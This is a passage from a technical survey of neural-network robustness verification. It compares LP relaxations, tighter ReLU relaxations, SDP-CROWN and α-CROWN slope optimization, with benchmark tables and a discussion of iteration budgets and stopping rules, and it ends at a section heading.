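|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% | 35–40% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% | 18–37% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 6.11–11.38% | 36–45% |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 18–26% |
| Provable | 0.10 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 28% |
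| Provable | 0.30 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 95% |

The last column is the improvement from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL divided by the distance from LP-GREEDY to the exact value. MILP ran out of time on some images for the first two kinds of training, so the exact value and the share in the last column are known only as ranges there.

On the normally and adversarially trained networks, LP-ALL never closed more than 45% of the gap, and Salman and colleagues concluded that this relaxation has an inherent barrier to tight verification. But in their results for provably trained networks, the LP closed between 78% and 95% of the gap for allowed changes of 0.2 to 0.4. They give this little weight because the improvement is only four to seven percentage points and those networks are poor classifiers; the one trained for changes of 0.3 misclassifies 39% of the unaltered images. Still, the result shows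 that the relaxation gap depends heavily on how the network was trained.

In a network with a second hidden layer, the effects of better optimization and better intermediate bounds are hard to separate. One network in the experiment had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. The inputs to these neurons depend directly on the image, so even the quick intermediate bounds are exact, and the whole improvement comes from better dual variables. Perfect optimization reduced the share of unverified images from 67.50% to 60.14%, while the exact value is between 14.36% and 30.81%. It therefore closed 14% to 20% of the gap to the exact value.

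### How much further the certified radius reached

The second experiment measured the largest pixel change for which each method could verify an image. It covered convolutional and deeper networks, with ten images for each, and used PGD to find an upper limit on the true radius. These are the average radii for a small convolutional network, multiplied by 1,000:

| Data and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | Gap closed by LP-LAST | Gap closed by LP-ALL |
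|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 | 3% | 10% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 | 4% | 15% |
| MNIST, provable | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 | 3% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 | 16% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, provable | 67.34 | 72.27 | 77.84 | 157.01 | 5% | 12% |

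Across all the trained networks, LP-LAST closed between 1% and 16% of the distance to the PGD radius, and LP-ALL closed between 5% and 30%. On many of these networks, most of the improvement came from the intermediate bounds.

These shares are probably somewhat too low. PGD may miss the nearest adversarial example, which would make the true gap smaller. The search for the LP radii was also coarse, stopping once the change fell below 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius. Several LP-LAST averages are exactly 5% above the LP-GREEDY average, so the real optimum could be as much as another 5% higher. An extra 5% would double LP-LAST's share to about 20% on the provably trained MNIST network, but raise it to only about 5% on the normally trained one.

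A small increase in radius can still verify many more images if their certified radii cluster around the required one. On the adversarially trained network in the first experiment, LP-ALL verified 9.8 percentage points more images than LP-GREEDY at a change of 0.05, or about 980 more of the 10,000 test images. Anyone who only needs more verified instances may find that gain worthwhile, even if most of the gap remains.

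### Why a better optimizer cannot pass the limit

The three-neuron example with b = 0.7 has an exact value of 0.2 and an LP value of −0.05. The LP attains its value at the input x = 0 with neuron outputs of 0, 0 and 0.75. The real third neuron outputs 0.5 there, but its triangle contains 0.75, so the relaxation allows this combination. Its margin is 0 + 0 − 0.75 + 0.7 = −0.05.

Every choice of slopes gives a linear function that stays at or below the margin throughout the relaxation, including at this false counterexample. In the example, that function is (a₁ − a₂ − 0.75)x − 0.05, which equals −0.05 at x = 0 for any slopes, so its minimum over the region can't be higher than −0.05. A different optimizer, a better starting point or more steps would change a₁ and a₂ but would not remove the false counterexample.

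The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same limit, although it starts from the network's actual equations. With the multipliers fixed, the solver minimizes a linear function of each neuron's input and output. A linear function on the triangle is lowest at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so the minimum over the actual input-output pairs equals the minimum over the triangle. Salman and colleagues extended this argument to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, by replacing the triangle with the tightest convex region around each function.

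If the bound has converged below zero, more steps on the same relaxation will not verify the instance. A run that keeps overshooting also looks flat, as the example with b = 0.79 did, so the verifier should reduce the step size before concluding that the bound has converged.

If a point satisfies all the constraints of the relaxation and has a margin of zero or less, the LP value can't be positive, so finding such a false counterexample removes the need to solve the linear program. The optimizer's steps can help to find one. With b = 0.7, the late steps alternate between two pairs of slopes, and the inputs that minimize the resulting linear functions are −1 and 1. Neither input gives a negative margin, but a forward pass from their average, x = 0, with the third neuron on its upper edge, finds the point with margin −0.05. On a larger network, such a search may fail even when a false counterexample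 exists, so a failed search is no reason to continue optimizing.

Changing the relaxation, by splitting a neuron or tightening the intermediate bounds, can remove these points. α-CROWN can tighten the intermediate bounds, which is how it can give a tighter bound than an LP that uses the initial ones. Salman and colleagues also point out that the relaxation treats the neurons in a layer as if each could independently take any value in its interval. A verifier can instead restrict several neurons jointly, as PMNR does for a few selected neurons, or relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

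### A tighter relaxation of each neuron

Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from two inputs between 0 and 1. The weighted sum z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the upper edge of the triangle is

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. The inequalities y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ are also valid, and together they allow only 0 at that point. The triangle can't represent them because it depends on the inputs only through their sum.

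In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues derived the full set of such inequalities for a ReLU with any number of inputs. Together, these inequalities give the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron when each of its inputs lies in an interval. At some points, the triangle relaxation is looser by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The two relaxations are identical for a neuron with a single input, so this method would not help in the three-neuron example.

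The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A verifier doesn't need them all, because it can find the one that a given point violates most, and the search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers around this search.

FastC2V is a form of bound propagation. It starts from DeepPoly, which uses the same slope rule as CROWN, and then repeats the following steps T times:

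1. Run a forward pass to find the neuron values at which the relaxation attains the current bound.
2. For each neuron, find the new inequality that these values violate most and, if there is one, use it in place of the current upper line.
3. Propagate the bound again and keep it if it is better than the best so far.

With T = 0, the method is DeepPoly. The slower verifier, OptC2V, solves the ordinary linear program for each neuron, adds the most violated inequalities and solves it again, for three rounds.

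The experiment used the first 1,000 test images for each network, apart from those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of verified images and the average time per image. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most any verifier could verify.

| Network | DeepPoly (T = 0) | FastC2V (T = 1) | LP | OptC2V | Attack limit |
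|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (136.7 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19.3 s) | 223 (385.6 s) | 384 (759.4 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25.2 s) | 344 (218.2 s) | 601 (402.8 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 307 (2,824.7 s) | 528 (3,450.7 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 746 |
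| MNIST ConvBig | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15.3 s) | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (104.8 s) | 482 |

The LP column shows the result of optimizing the ordinary relaxation perfectly at every neuron. On the 9×200 network, this took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly and verified 48 more images. One round of FastC2V took about ten times as long as DeepPoly and verified 133 more.

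ConvBig is the only network in the table trained for provable robustness, and the only one on which the LP verified more images than FastC2V. On ConvBig, the LP closed half of the distance between DeepPoly and the attack limit, compared with 6% to 14% on the other networks. This agrees with the earlier finding that optimizing the ordinary relaxation is most useful on networks trained to have good provable bounds.

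OptC2V verified the most images on every network. In a verifier that already solves linear programs at every neuron, the extra inequalities added only 22% to the time on the largest fully connected network and raised the number of verified images from 307 to 528. On ConvBig, they quadrupled the time and raised the number by 28.

The programs ran on a CPU without computing bounds in parallel, and they kept running even after they could have proved robustness. The absolute times are therefore much longer than a modern verifier would need.

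Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that running FastC2V for more than one iteration brought no improvement. They suggest that each new inequality is tighter in some parts of the input space and looser in others. In the two-input neuron, for example, replacing (x₁ + x₂)/2 with x₂ lowers the limit on y at (1, 0) from 0.5 to the correct value of 0, but raises it at (0, 1) from 0.5 to 1, although the neuron outputs 0 there too. The next worst point can then be where the limit has become looser. OptC2V avoids this by keeping the old inequalities when it adds new ones, but it needs a linear-programming solver to handle them all.

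### Cheap steps first, then selected constraints

A dual solver can also keep the old inequalities and add tighter ones. Each inequality has a multiplier, and adding one with a multiplier of zero leaves the bound unchanged. The solver can therefore optimize the ordinary relaxation first, then add a few tighter constraints this way and continue from the same bound.

The Active Set solver in *Scaling the Convex Barrier* starts with 500 steps on Big-M, a dual of the triangle relaxation that takes little compute. It then resets the step size and begins to add the constraints that the current inner minimizer violates most, which are also those whose multipliers have the largest supergradients. It adds two per neuron every 450 steps, up to a limit of seven. De Palma and colleagues found it effective to add constraints before the previous stage had converged. Waiting would take more time, and the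 inner minimizer generally doesn't solve the linear program even when the multipliers are optimal.

Steps with the added constraints take longer than steps without them. In a convolutional layer, for example, the solver has to switch individual weights on and off as the filter moves across the image, which standard software doesn't support efficiently. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same running time. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, a run with only 80 Active Set steps gave markedly better bounds than a run that spent the same time entirely on the dual without the added constraints. The same was true for an adversarially trained network.

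At 600 iterations, Active Set also had better average bounds than Gurobi with one extra constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. The bounds improved significantly again when the time doubled and when it quadrupled. The dual that takes less compute could not have produced these improvements however long it ran, because it cannot improve on the LP value.

Another solver, Saddle Point, handles all the constraints without storing each one, so its memory use stays fixed during a run. In short runs it rarely improved on the dual that takes less compute, and it became competitive only when given more time.

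Better bounds do not always make a complete verifier faster. De Palma and colleagues tested this with branch and bound on 100 true properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties left undecided:

| Bounding method | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
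| Big-M only, 180 steps | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Big-M, then Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s; 10,449; 7% | 163 s; 2,402; 3% | 200 s; 2,710; 2% |
| Big-M, then Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s; 4,806; 6% | 181 s; 1,404; 3% | 148 s; 1,062; 1% |
| Big-M, then Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 s; 7,485; 6% | 286 s; 1,635; 3% | 251 s; 1,119; 1% |

Adding 100 steps on the tighter relaxation cut the search time on all three networks, by half or more on the first two. Going from 100 to 600 steps sped up the search on two networks and slowed it on the third. At 1,650 steps the search was slower than at 100 on every network. So even with a tighter relaxation, it is still necessary to choose how many steps to run.

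The combined methods do not use the expensive bound on every subproblem. They estimate whether it will pay for itself. If each split raises the bound by i on average and the current bound is −B, the search needs about B/i more levels of splits, and the number of subproblems doubles at each level. A relaxation that is tighter by Δ saves Δ/i levels, which makes a large search tree smaller by a factor of about

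2^(Δ/i)

The verifier switches to the tighter relaxation if this factor exceeds the ratio of the two running times. For example, it uses a relaxation that improves the bound as much as three splits would if that relaxation takes less than eight times as long. The rule may also explain why the runs with 1,650 steps went through more subproblems than those with 600. The ratio of running times is higher in the longer runs, so the verifier uses the faster bound for more of the search.

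A tight bound can take too long to compute. With one extra constraint per neuron, Gurobi needed only 1,572 subproblems on average for the smallest network, but it took 949 seconds and left 15% of properties undecided.

### When the input region is a ball

The relaxation gap can be much larger when the input region is not a box. An ℓ₂ perturbation limits the total length of the change to the image, so the region is a ball. Bound propagation still builds its relaxation from an interval for each neuron, as if all the neurons could reach their extremes together. In n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

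*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tightens bounds with an idea from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that can represent how neurons vary together. Ordinary semidefinite verifiers are too slow for large networks because their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. SDP-CROWN keeps the linear functions of bound propagation and tightens only their constant terms, using one new parameter λ per layer. Every λ above zero gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize λ along with the slopes and stop at any time.

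For example, suppose the margin is −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), with (x₁, x₂) in a ball of radius 1 around zero. The exact minimum is −√2, or about −1.41. Both output weights are negative, so bound propagation uses the upper lines, which leaves no slopes to optimize and no way to improve the bound by optimizing them. The resulting linear lower bound is −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, which has a minimum of about −1.71 on the ball. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant −1 with −1/√2, which raises the minimum to exactly −√2.

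Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network, with a single V100 graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified and the average time, with a limit from PGD attacks in the last column:

| Network | α-CROWN | LP-ALL | SDP-CROWN | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
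| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 2.5% (47 s) | too slow | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

On CNN-C, LP-ALL took roughly 200 times as long as α-CROWN and verified the same percentage of images. SDP-CROWN took less than twice as long as α-CROWN and closed 80% of the gap to the PGD limit. On ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, branch and bound helped little. β-CROWN, which adds splitting to α-CROWN, verified 5% of images in 289 seconds.

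The networks suit methods of this kind. Chiu and colleagues retrained them so that a small change in the input, measured by its length, could cause only a small change in the output. On ConvLarge, multiplying together upper limits on each layer's sensitivity to such changes verified 47.5% of images in 1.2 seconds in total. The results also don't carry over to regions where each pixel can change independently, because the box is then the true input region and SDP-CROWN loses its main advantage.

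SDP-CROWN also fails to verify some images that other methods can. On the fully connected MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 36% of images, more than SDP-CROWN, but took 302 seconds on average. A full semidefinite program verified 53%, one percentage point below the PGD limit, but it needed about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow to run on any of the other networks.

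## α-CROWN: gradient steps on slopes and rules for stopping

The LP value limits an optimizer only while the intermediate bounds stay fixed. LP-ALL raises that limit by solving a linear program for every neuron, which can take a day per image. α-CROWN can raise the limit with the same gradient steps that tighten the output bound. Xu and colleagues built a branch-and-bound verifier on these steps in 2020. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, still relies on them, and its users must choose how many steps to allow and when to stop early.

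### One iteration

An iteration starts with one set of slopes and ends with a slightly different one:

1. CROWN bounds each hidden layer in turn and then the margin. The result for the margin is a linear function c·x + d, and both c and d depend on the slopes.
2. A formula gives the minimum of this function over the input region. If each input can differ from its original value in x₀ by up to ε, the minimum is c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). This is the current bound.
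3. The loss is the negative of the bound, because standard optimizers minimize. If the verifier works on several margins or subproblems at once, it usually adds up their losses.
4. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training neural networks, goes through steps 1 and 2 in reverse and finds how the bound changes with each slope.
5. The optimizer moves the slopes. Any slope that has left [0, 1] goes back to the nearest end, and the step size shrinks by a constant factor.

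According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), T iterations require T full backward passes. Bounding layer l takes l substitution steps, so a full pass, which covers every layer, takes 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 steps in a network with L layers. With ten layers, that is 55 steps, compared with ten for the margin alone.

The hidden layers also have many more quantities to bound. Xu and colleagues' Wide network for CIFAR-10 has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. The first layer's intermediate bounds are exact and never change, but each of the other 2,148 neurons needs a lower and an upper bound, so an iteration that recomputes them all computes 4,296 intermediate bounds to improve one margin. A graphics processor can compute these in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

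Automatic differentiation usually takes one to two times as long as the calculation it differentiates. An iteration therefore takes roughly as long as two to three CROWN passes, and 100 iterations take as long as 200 to 300 passes.

### How the steps can beat a linear program

To see how α-CROWN can exceed an LP value, feed the three neurons of the earlier example into a fourth:

z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

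margin = 1 − ReLU(z)

The true maximum of z is 0.5, so the exact margin is 0.5. CROWN starts with all slopes at 1 and bounds z between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper edge of the fourth neuron's triangle is then 0.5(z + 1.5), so the starting bound on the margin is 1 − 0.5(1.5 + 1.5) = −0.5.

If the solver keeps that interval, no choice of slopes can prove the property. The relaxation of the first layer allows z to reach 0.75, so even perfect optimization of the margin gives an LP value of 1 − 0.5(0.75 + 1.5) = −0.125.

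But the slopes also determine the interval for z. When a₁ − a₂ = 0.75, CROWN can prove that z never exceeds 0.75. The upper edge then drops to (z + 1.5)/3, and the bound on the margin rises to 1 − (0.75 + 1.5)/3 = 0.25, which proves the property.

The gradient includes both effects. If a₂ falls from 1 to 0.9 at the start, the bound rises by 0.05 with the interval fixed and by 0.1 with the interval recomputed. A linear-programming solver can't account for both. The upper edge is u(z − l)/(u − l), so if l and u were variables, the program would have to multiply and divide variables and would no longer be linear.

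Xu and colleagues plot 200 iterations of their optimizer, during which it overtook the initial LP value. They don't say how many iterations this took, and the plot is an illustration, not an average over a test set.

In the four-neuron example, the same slopes are best for bounding z and the margin. On a real network, bounding each hidden neuron may require different slopes in the layers before it. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proved that CROWN and a linear program give the same bound if both use the same lines for every neuron they bound. It also pointed out that a verifier can choose separate lines for each neuron to get the tightest bounds on that neuron.

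Storing a separate set of slopes for bounding each neuron and the margin takes a lot of memory. If every ReLU in the Wide network were unstable, this would require about nine million numbers, or twice that with different slopes for lower and upper bounds. If all neurons in a layer shared one set, about 16,500 would be enough. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the settings page for the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, describes sharing as a way to save memory on very large models in exchange for slightly looser bounds.

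By default, the library holds intermediate bounds fixed and optimizes only the last layer's bounds. Each iteration then takes much less computation, but the final bound again cannot exceed the LP value. Users can change this default. In its slides for *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that leading verifiers struggle to tighten intermediate bounds efficiently. Its method uses the constraints that arise during branch and bound to shrink the input region and tighten bounds at any layer. The paper reports that this cut the number of subproblems by 96% in some instances.

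### Where concavity ends

In a network with one hidden layer, the value of the linear function from step 1 at any given input is linear in the slopes. The bound is the minimum of these values over all inputs, so it is concave in the slopes. Gradient steps that shrink on a well-chosen schedule therefore approach the LP value from any starting point.

With two hidden layers, the slopes multiply each other. Suppose a bound contains the term −|ac − 0.5|, where a is the slope of a first-layer neuron and c is the slope of a second-layer neuron it feeds. The term reaches its maximum, 0, when (a, c) is (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1). Halfway between them, at (0.75, 0.75), it is about −0.06. A concave function can't dip between two maxima, so the term isn't concave in a and c together.

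A run can also get stuck. If a and c are both 0, the term is −0.5, and changing only one of them has no effect because the other is still 0. Both derivatives are therefore zero, so the optimizer has no direction to move in. CROWN's rule sets every initial slope to 0 or 1, so this can happen at the start of a run. In a large network, other paths often provide a gradient, but this isn't guaranteed.

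With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the LP value, so one can measure how far a run fell short of it. If the run also optimizes the intermediate bounds, the triangle relaxations change at every step, and no single linear program gives the best attainable bound. Xu and colleagues say that gradient descent can't guarantee a global optimum in this case. If the bound stops improving, the slopes might be optimal, the step size might be too large, or the run might be stuck.

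### What ten steps per subproblem achieved

Xu and colleagues tested their verifier on three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. Each property concerned one image and one wrong class, and each run had an hour, one CPU core and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. The properties came from earlier work by Lu and Kumar, who had grouped the Base network's properties by how long BaBSR took to solve them. BaBSR is an older verifier that solves linear programs. It took up to 800 seconds on easy properties, up to 2,400 on medium ones and longer on hard ones.

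Their verifier took 100 gradient steps on the original problem and up to 10 on each subproblem. It stopped earlier if the bound became positive or no longer improved. To separate the effect of these steps from that of processing hundreds of subproblems at once, they also ran it with each feature removed. These are the average times in seconds:

| Properties | BaBSR | Batches, no slope optimization | Slope optimization, no batches | Both |
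|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Without slope optimization, the batched verifier was slower than BaBSR on every group, even though it ran on a graphics processor. The bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them. Adding the gradient steps made the verifier about 5 to 50 times as fast, and the gain on the harder groups was probably larger than measured because of the one-hour limit. The experiment only compared 10 steps per subproblem with none, so we can't tell from it whether 5 or 50 would have been better.

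Even on a single CPU core without a GPU, the verifier was much faster than BaBSR and competitive with GNN-online, which had a GPU and uses a neural network to choose its splits. Hardware therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

A closer rival was branch and bound with Lagrangian decomposition, which also runs on a graphics processor. Xu and colleagues say that it typically needs hundreds of iterations to converge on one subproblem. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties left undecided:

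| Properties | Lagrangian decomposition | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 15.7 s; 1,371; 0% | 11.9 s; 2,589; 0% |
| Base, medium | 51.9 s; 6,482; 0.4% | 42.0 s; 9,233; 0% |
| Base, hard | 628 s; 91,880; 13.4% | 634 s; 96,755; 13.0% |
| Wide | 511 s; 45,855; 11.4% | 375 s; 53,481; 8.5% |
| Deep | 230 s; 6,721; 4.4% | 82 s; 1,439; 1.6% |

On the Base and Wide networks, α-CROWN went through more subproblems than decomposition but spent less time on each, about 4.6 milliseconds compared with 11.4 for the easy properties. On the Deep network, it spent more time on each subproblem, about 57 milliseconds compared with 34, but needed only about a fifth as many. Optimizing the intermediate bounds may explain this, since a deeper network has more layers in which loose bounds can build up. Xu and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

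Inside branch and bound, α-CROWN ignores the split conditions, and more gradient steps can't correct for this. A linear program enforces them, so α-CROWN's best bound can be lower than the LP value even with the same intermediate bounds. β-CROWN addresses this by adding a multiplier for each split.

### Default budgets in current software

MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the α,β-CROWN defaults for MATLAB R2026a. The table compares them with auto_LiRPA's own defaults, taken from its undated settings page, and with the settings in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A dash means the source gives no value.

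| Setting | Xu and colleagues | auto_LiRPA | α,β-CROWN in R2026a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations on the original problem | 100 | — | 100 |
| Iterations per subproblem | 10 | — | 50 |
| Initial step size for slopes | — | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Step size for slopes in subproblems | — | — | 0.01 |
| Step-size factor per iteration | — | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Iterations without improvement before stopping | — | 10 | 10 |

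The budget per subproblem is five times what it was in 2020, but the documentation gives no measurements to justify the increase. MathWorks warns that defaults depend on the algorithm the user selects.

The step-size factor needs to suit the number of iterations. If each iteration multiplies the step size by 0.98, the step size falls to about 13% of its initial value after 100 iterations and to less than 2% after 200, so the second hundred can change the slopes only slightly. With a factor of 0.99, it is still about 13% after 200 iterations. MathWorks recommends a larger factor, such as 0.99, for longer runs.

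Inside branch and bound, the step size starts at 0.01, and the steps over 50 iterations add up to about 0.32. Adam moves a slope by roughly the step size per iteration when the gradient keeps the same sign, so a slope can cross about a third of its range. That is enough only if the subproblem starts from good slopes, such as those found before the split.

Configurations for particular benchmarks may use more or less optimization than the defaults. For ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, MathWorks reproduces a configuration that starts with plain CROWN and splits the input region instead of neurons. If a problem is still undecided after 20 seconds, it switches to α-CROWN for at most 10 iterations. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting the region quickly makes the pieces small enough for CROWN.

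By contrast, a configuration file on Hugging Face, *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, allows 200 iterations with a factor of 0.99 for a benchmark from power-grid optimization. It also sets the limit on iterations without improvement to 200, so that rule can never end a run early.

### Which stopping rules can lose a proof

Adam behaves differently from the fixed steps in the first example. The table shows Adam's progress on the original three-neuron network, starting from slopes of 1. The run uses auto_LiRPA's default step size and factor, and Adam's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999. As before, b is the output bias.

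| Step | Bound, b = 1 | Bound, b = 0.763 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.737 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −0.227 |
| 7 | 0.206 | −0.031 |
| 9 | 0.000 | −0.237 |
| 11 | 0.234 | −0.003 |
| 13 | −0.102 | −0.339 |
| 21 | 0.178 | −0.059 |
| 36 | 0.240 | 0.003 |

The larger steps prove the property for b = 1 after two iterations instead of six. But Adam averages recent gradients, so the slopes keep moving in the same direction for a while after they pass the peak. Two steps after reaching 0.234, the bound is negative again.

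Stopping as soon as the bound is positive can't lose a proof, apart from the rounding problems described earlier. For b = 1, it saves 98 of 100 iterations. Xu and colleagues used this rule, but auto_LiRPA leaves it off unless the calling program supplies a stopping criterion. Without one, a run continues until it uses up its budget or the bound stops improving, even if the first iteration proved the property.

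Proving that an image keeps its label requires a positive bound on the margin over every wrong class. The library offers stopping criteria based on the minimum, mean, maximum or sum of these bounds, but only the minimum ensures that every class is proved. If two bounds are 0.4 and −0.1, their mean, maximum and sum are all positive, so any of these would stop the run with one class unproved. The maximum is appropriate when proving one of several inequalities is enough.

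Even the minimum can miss a proof if it is computed only from the current step's bounds. When margins share slopes, one margin's bound may be positive at step 3 but negative again by step 8, when another's first becomes positive. Both positive bounds are valid, so a verifier should keep the best bound for each margin and apply the criterion to those.

auto_LiRPA keeps the best result by default instead of returning the last one. The documentation adds a qualification: the library starts saving the best bounds only after half of the iterations, which MathWorks explains as a way to save time. If a verifier applies this to the output bound and has no criterion for stopping at a positive value, it can lose a proof that appears only in the first half. Stopping at the first positive bound removes the risk.

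The limit on iterations without improvement (patience) can also prevent a proof. In the table, the bound at step 11 is the best until step 36, so a run with a patience of 10 stops at step 21. For b = 0.763, the best bound at that point is −0.003 and the instance remains undecided, although continuing to step 36 would have proved it. For b = 0.7, where the LP value is −0.05, stopping at step 21 avoids 79 useless iterations out of 100. The rule can't distinguish these cases because the two curves differ only by a constant.

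Stopping too early on a subproblem is less serious inside branch and bound, because the verifier can split the subproblem and try again. The mistake makes the run longer, but it loses the proof only if the whole run reaches its time limit. In a run without splitting, the instance stays undecided.

A verifier can also remove solved subproblems from a batch and continue with the rest. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes a decision threshold that makes the optimizer continue only on subproblems whose bounds are at or below it. If 48 subproblems in a batch of 64 need 5 steps and the other 16 need 50, optimizing all of them for 50 steps takes 3,200 subproblem steps, whereas removing the solved ones reduces this to 1,040. The verifier loses no proofs as long as it has recorded the positive bounds.

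The saving in time may be smaller, because a graphics processor can take almost as long on a quarter-full batch as on a full one, and rearranging the batch also takes time. That may be why some configurations don't use such rules. The power-grid file turns off pruning within iterations, with no stated reason. In R2026a, α,β-CROWN has an option, also off by default, that removes wrong classes CROWN has ruled out before α-CROWN starts. If CROWN has proved seven of nine margins, the option leaves only two to optimize, and the seven proofs remain valid.

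## Luna and SLiR: design choices at a fixed iteration budget

Two verifiers that each take 20 steps can end with different bounds because they may start at different points or adjust different numbers. Two studies from 2026 kept the number of steps fixed. LeCates and Wu compared Luna, their C++ implementation of α-CROWN, with auto_LiRPA. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues changed the lines that bound each neuron and counted verified instances before and after optimization.

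### Which slopes Luna optimizes

Luna creates slopes only for unstable neurons, since a slope for a stable one would take up memory without affecting the bound.

An unstable neuron gets a separate slope for each layer from which a backward pass starts. For example, suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, a later hidden neuron receives ReLU(x) + 0.5x, and the margin is ReLU(x) − x. If the line ax bounds ReLU(x) from below, the lower bound on the hidden neuron's input is −(a + 0.5), which is best at a = 0. The lower bound on the margin is −(1 − a), which is best at a = 1. If both passes shared one slope, improving one bound would worsen the other. With separate slopes, both bounds are exact, at −0.5 and 0.

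Luna also optimizes lower and upper bounds in separate runs, each with its own slopes, because the slopes that give the best lower bound may give a poor upper bound. A budget of 20 therefore means 20 iterations for each bound. Proving that the margin is positive requires only the lower bound, so a verifier can use Luna's setting to skip the upper-bound run.

### Tightening intermediate bounds without losing the gradient

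Luna optimizes the intermediate bounds together with the output bound. A step that tightens the output bound may loosen the interval of some hidden neuron. The stored and newly computed bounds are both valid, so Luna keeps the tighter one.

Keeping the tighter bound causes a problem for the optimizer. In the four-neuron example, slopes a₁ and a₂ prove that the hidden input z is at most 0.75 + |a₁ − a₂ − 0.75|. Suppose the stored upper bound is 0.8 and the current slopes are 0.9 and 0.3, which prove only 0.9. The relaxation uses

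u = min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8

A small change in either slope might move the new bound from 0.9 to 0.89 or 0.91, but u would still be 0.8, so its derivative with respect to the slopes is zero. The slopes for bounding z are separate from those for bounding the margin, so they affect the margin only through this interval. They therefore receive no gradient, and plain gradient steps would leave them at 0.9 and 0.3 for the rest of the run, even though slopes of 0.95 and 0.2 would give a bound of 0.75, which is better than the stored 0.8.

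Luna avoids this with a straight-through estimator. The forward calculation still uses 0.8, but the backward calculation skips the minimum and passes the gradient on as if the relaxation had used 0.9. The optimizer can then keep improving the slopes until they give a tighter bound than the stored one.

The resulting gradient is not the true one, so a step may not immediately improve the output. But the inexact gradient can't invalidate the proof, because the estimator affects only which slopes the optimizer tries next, and every interval in the forward calculation is still proven.

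### Twenty iterations in two tools

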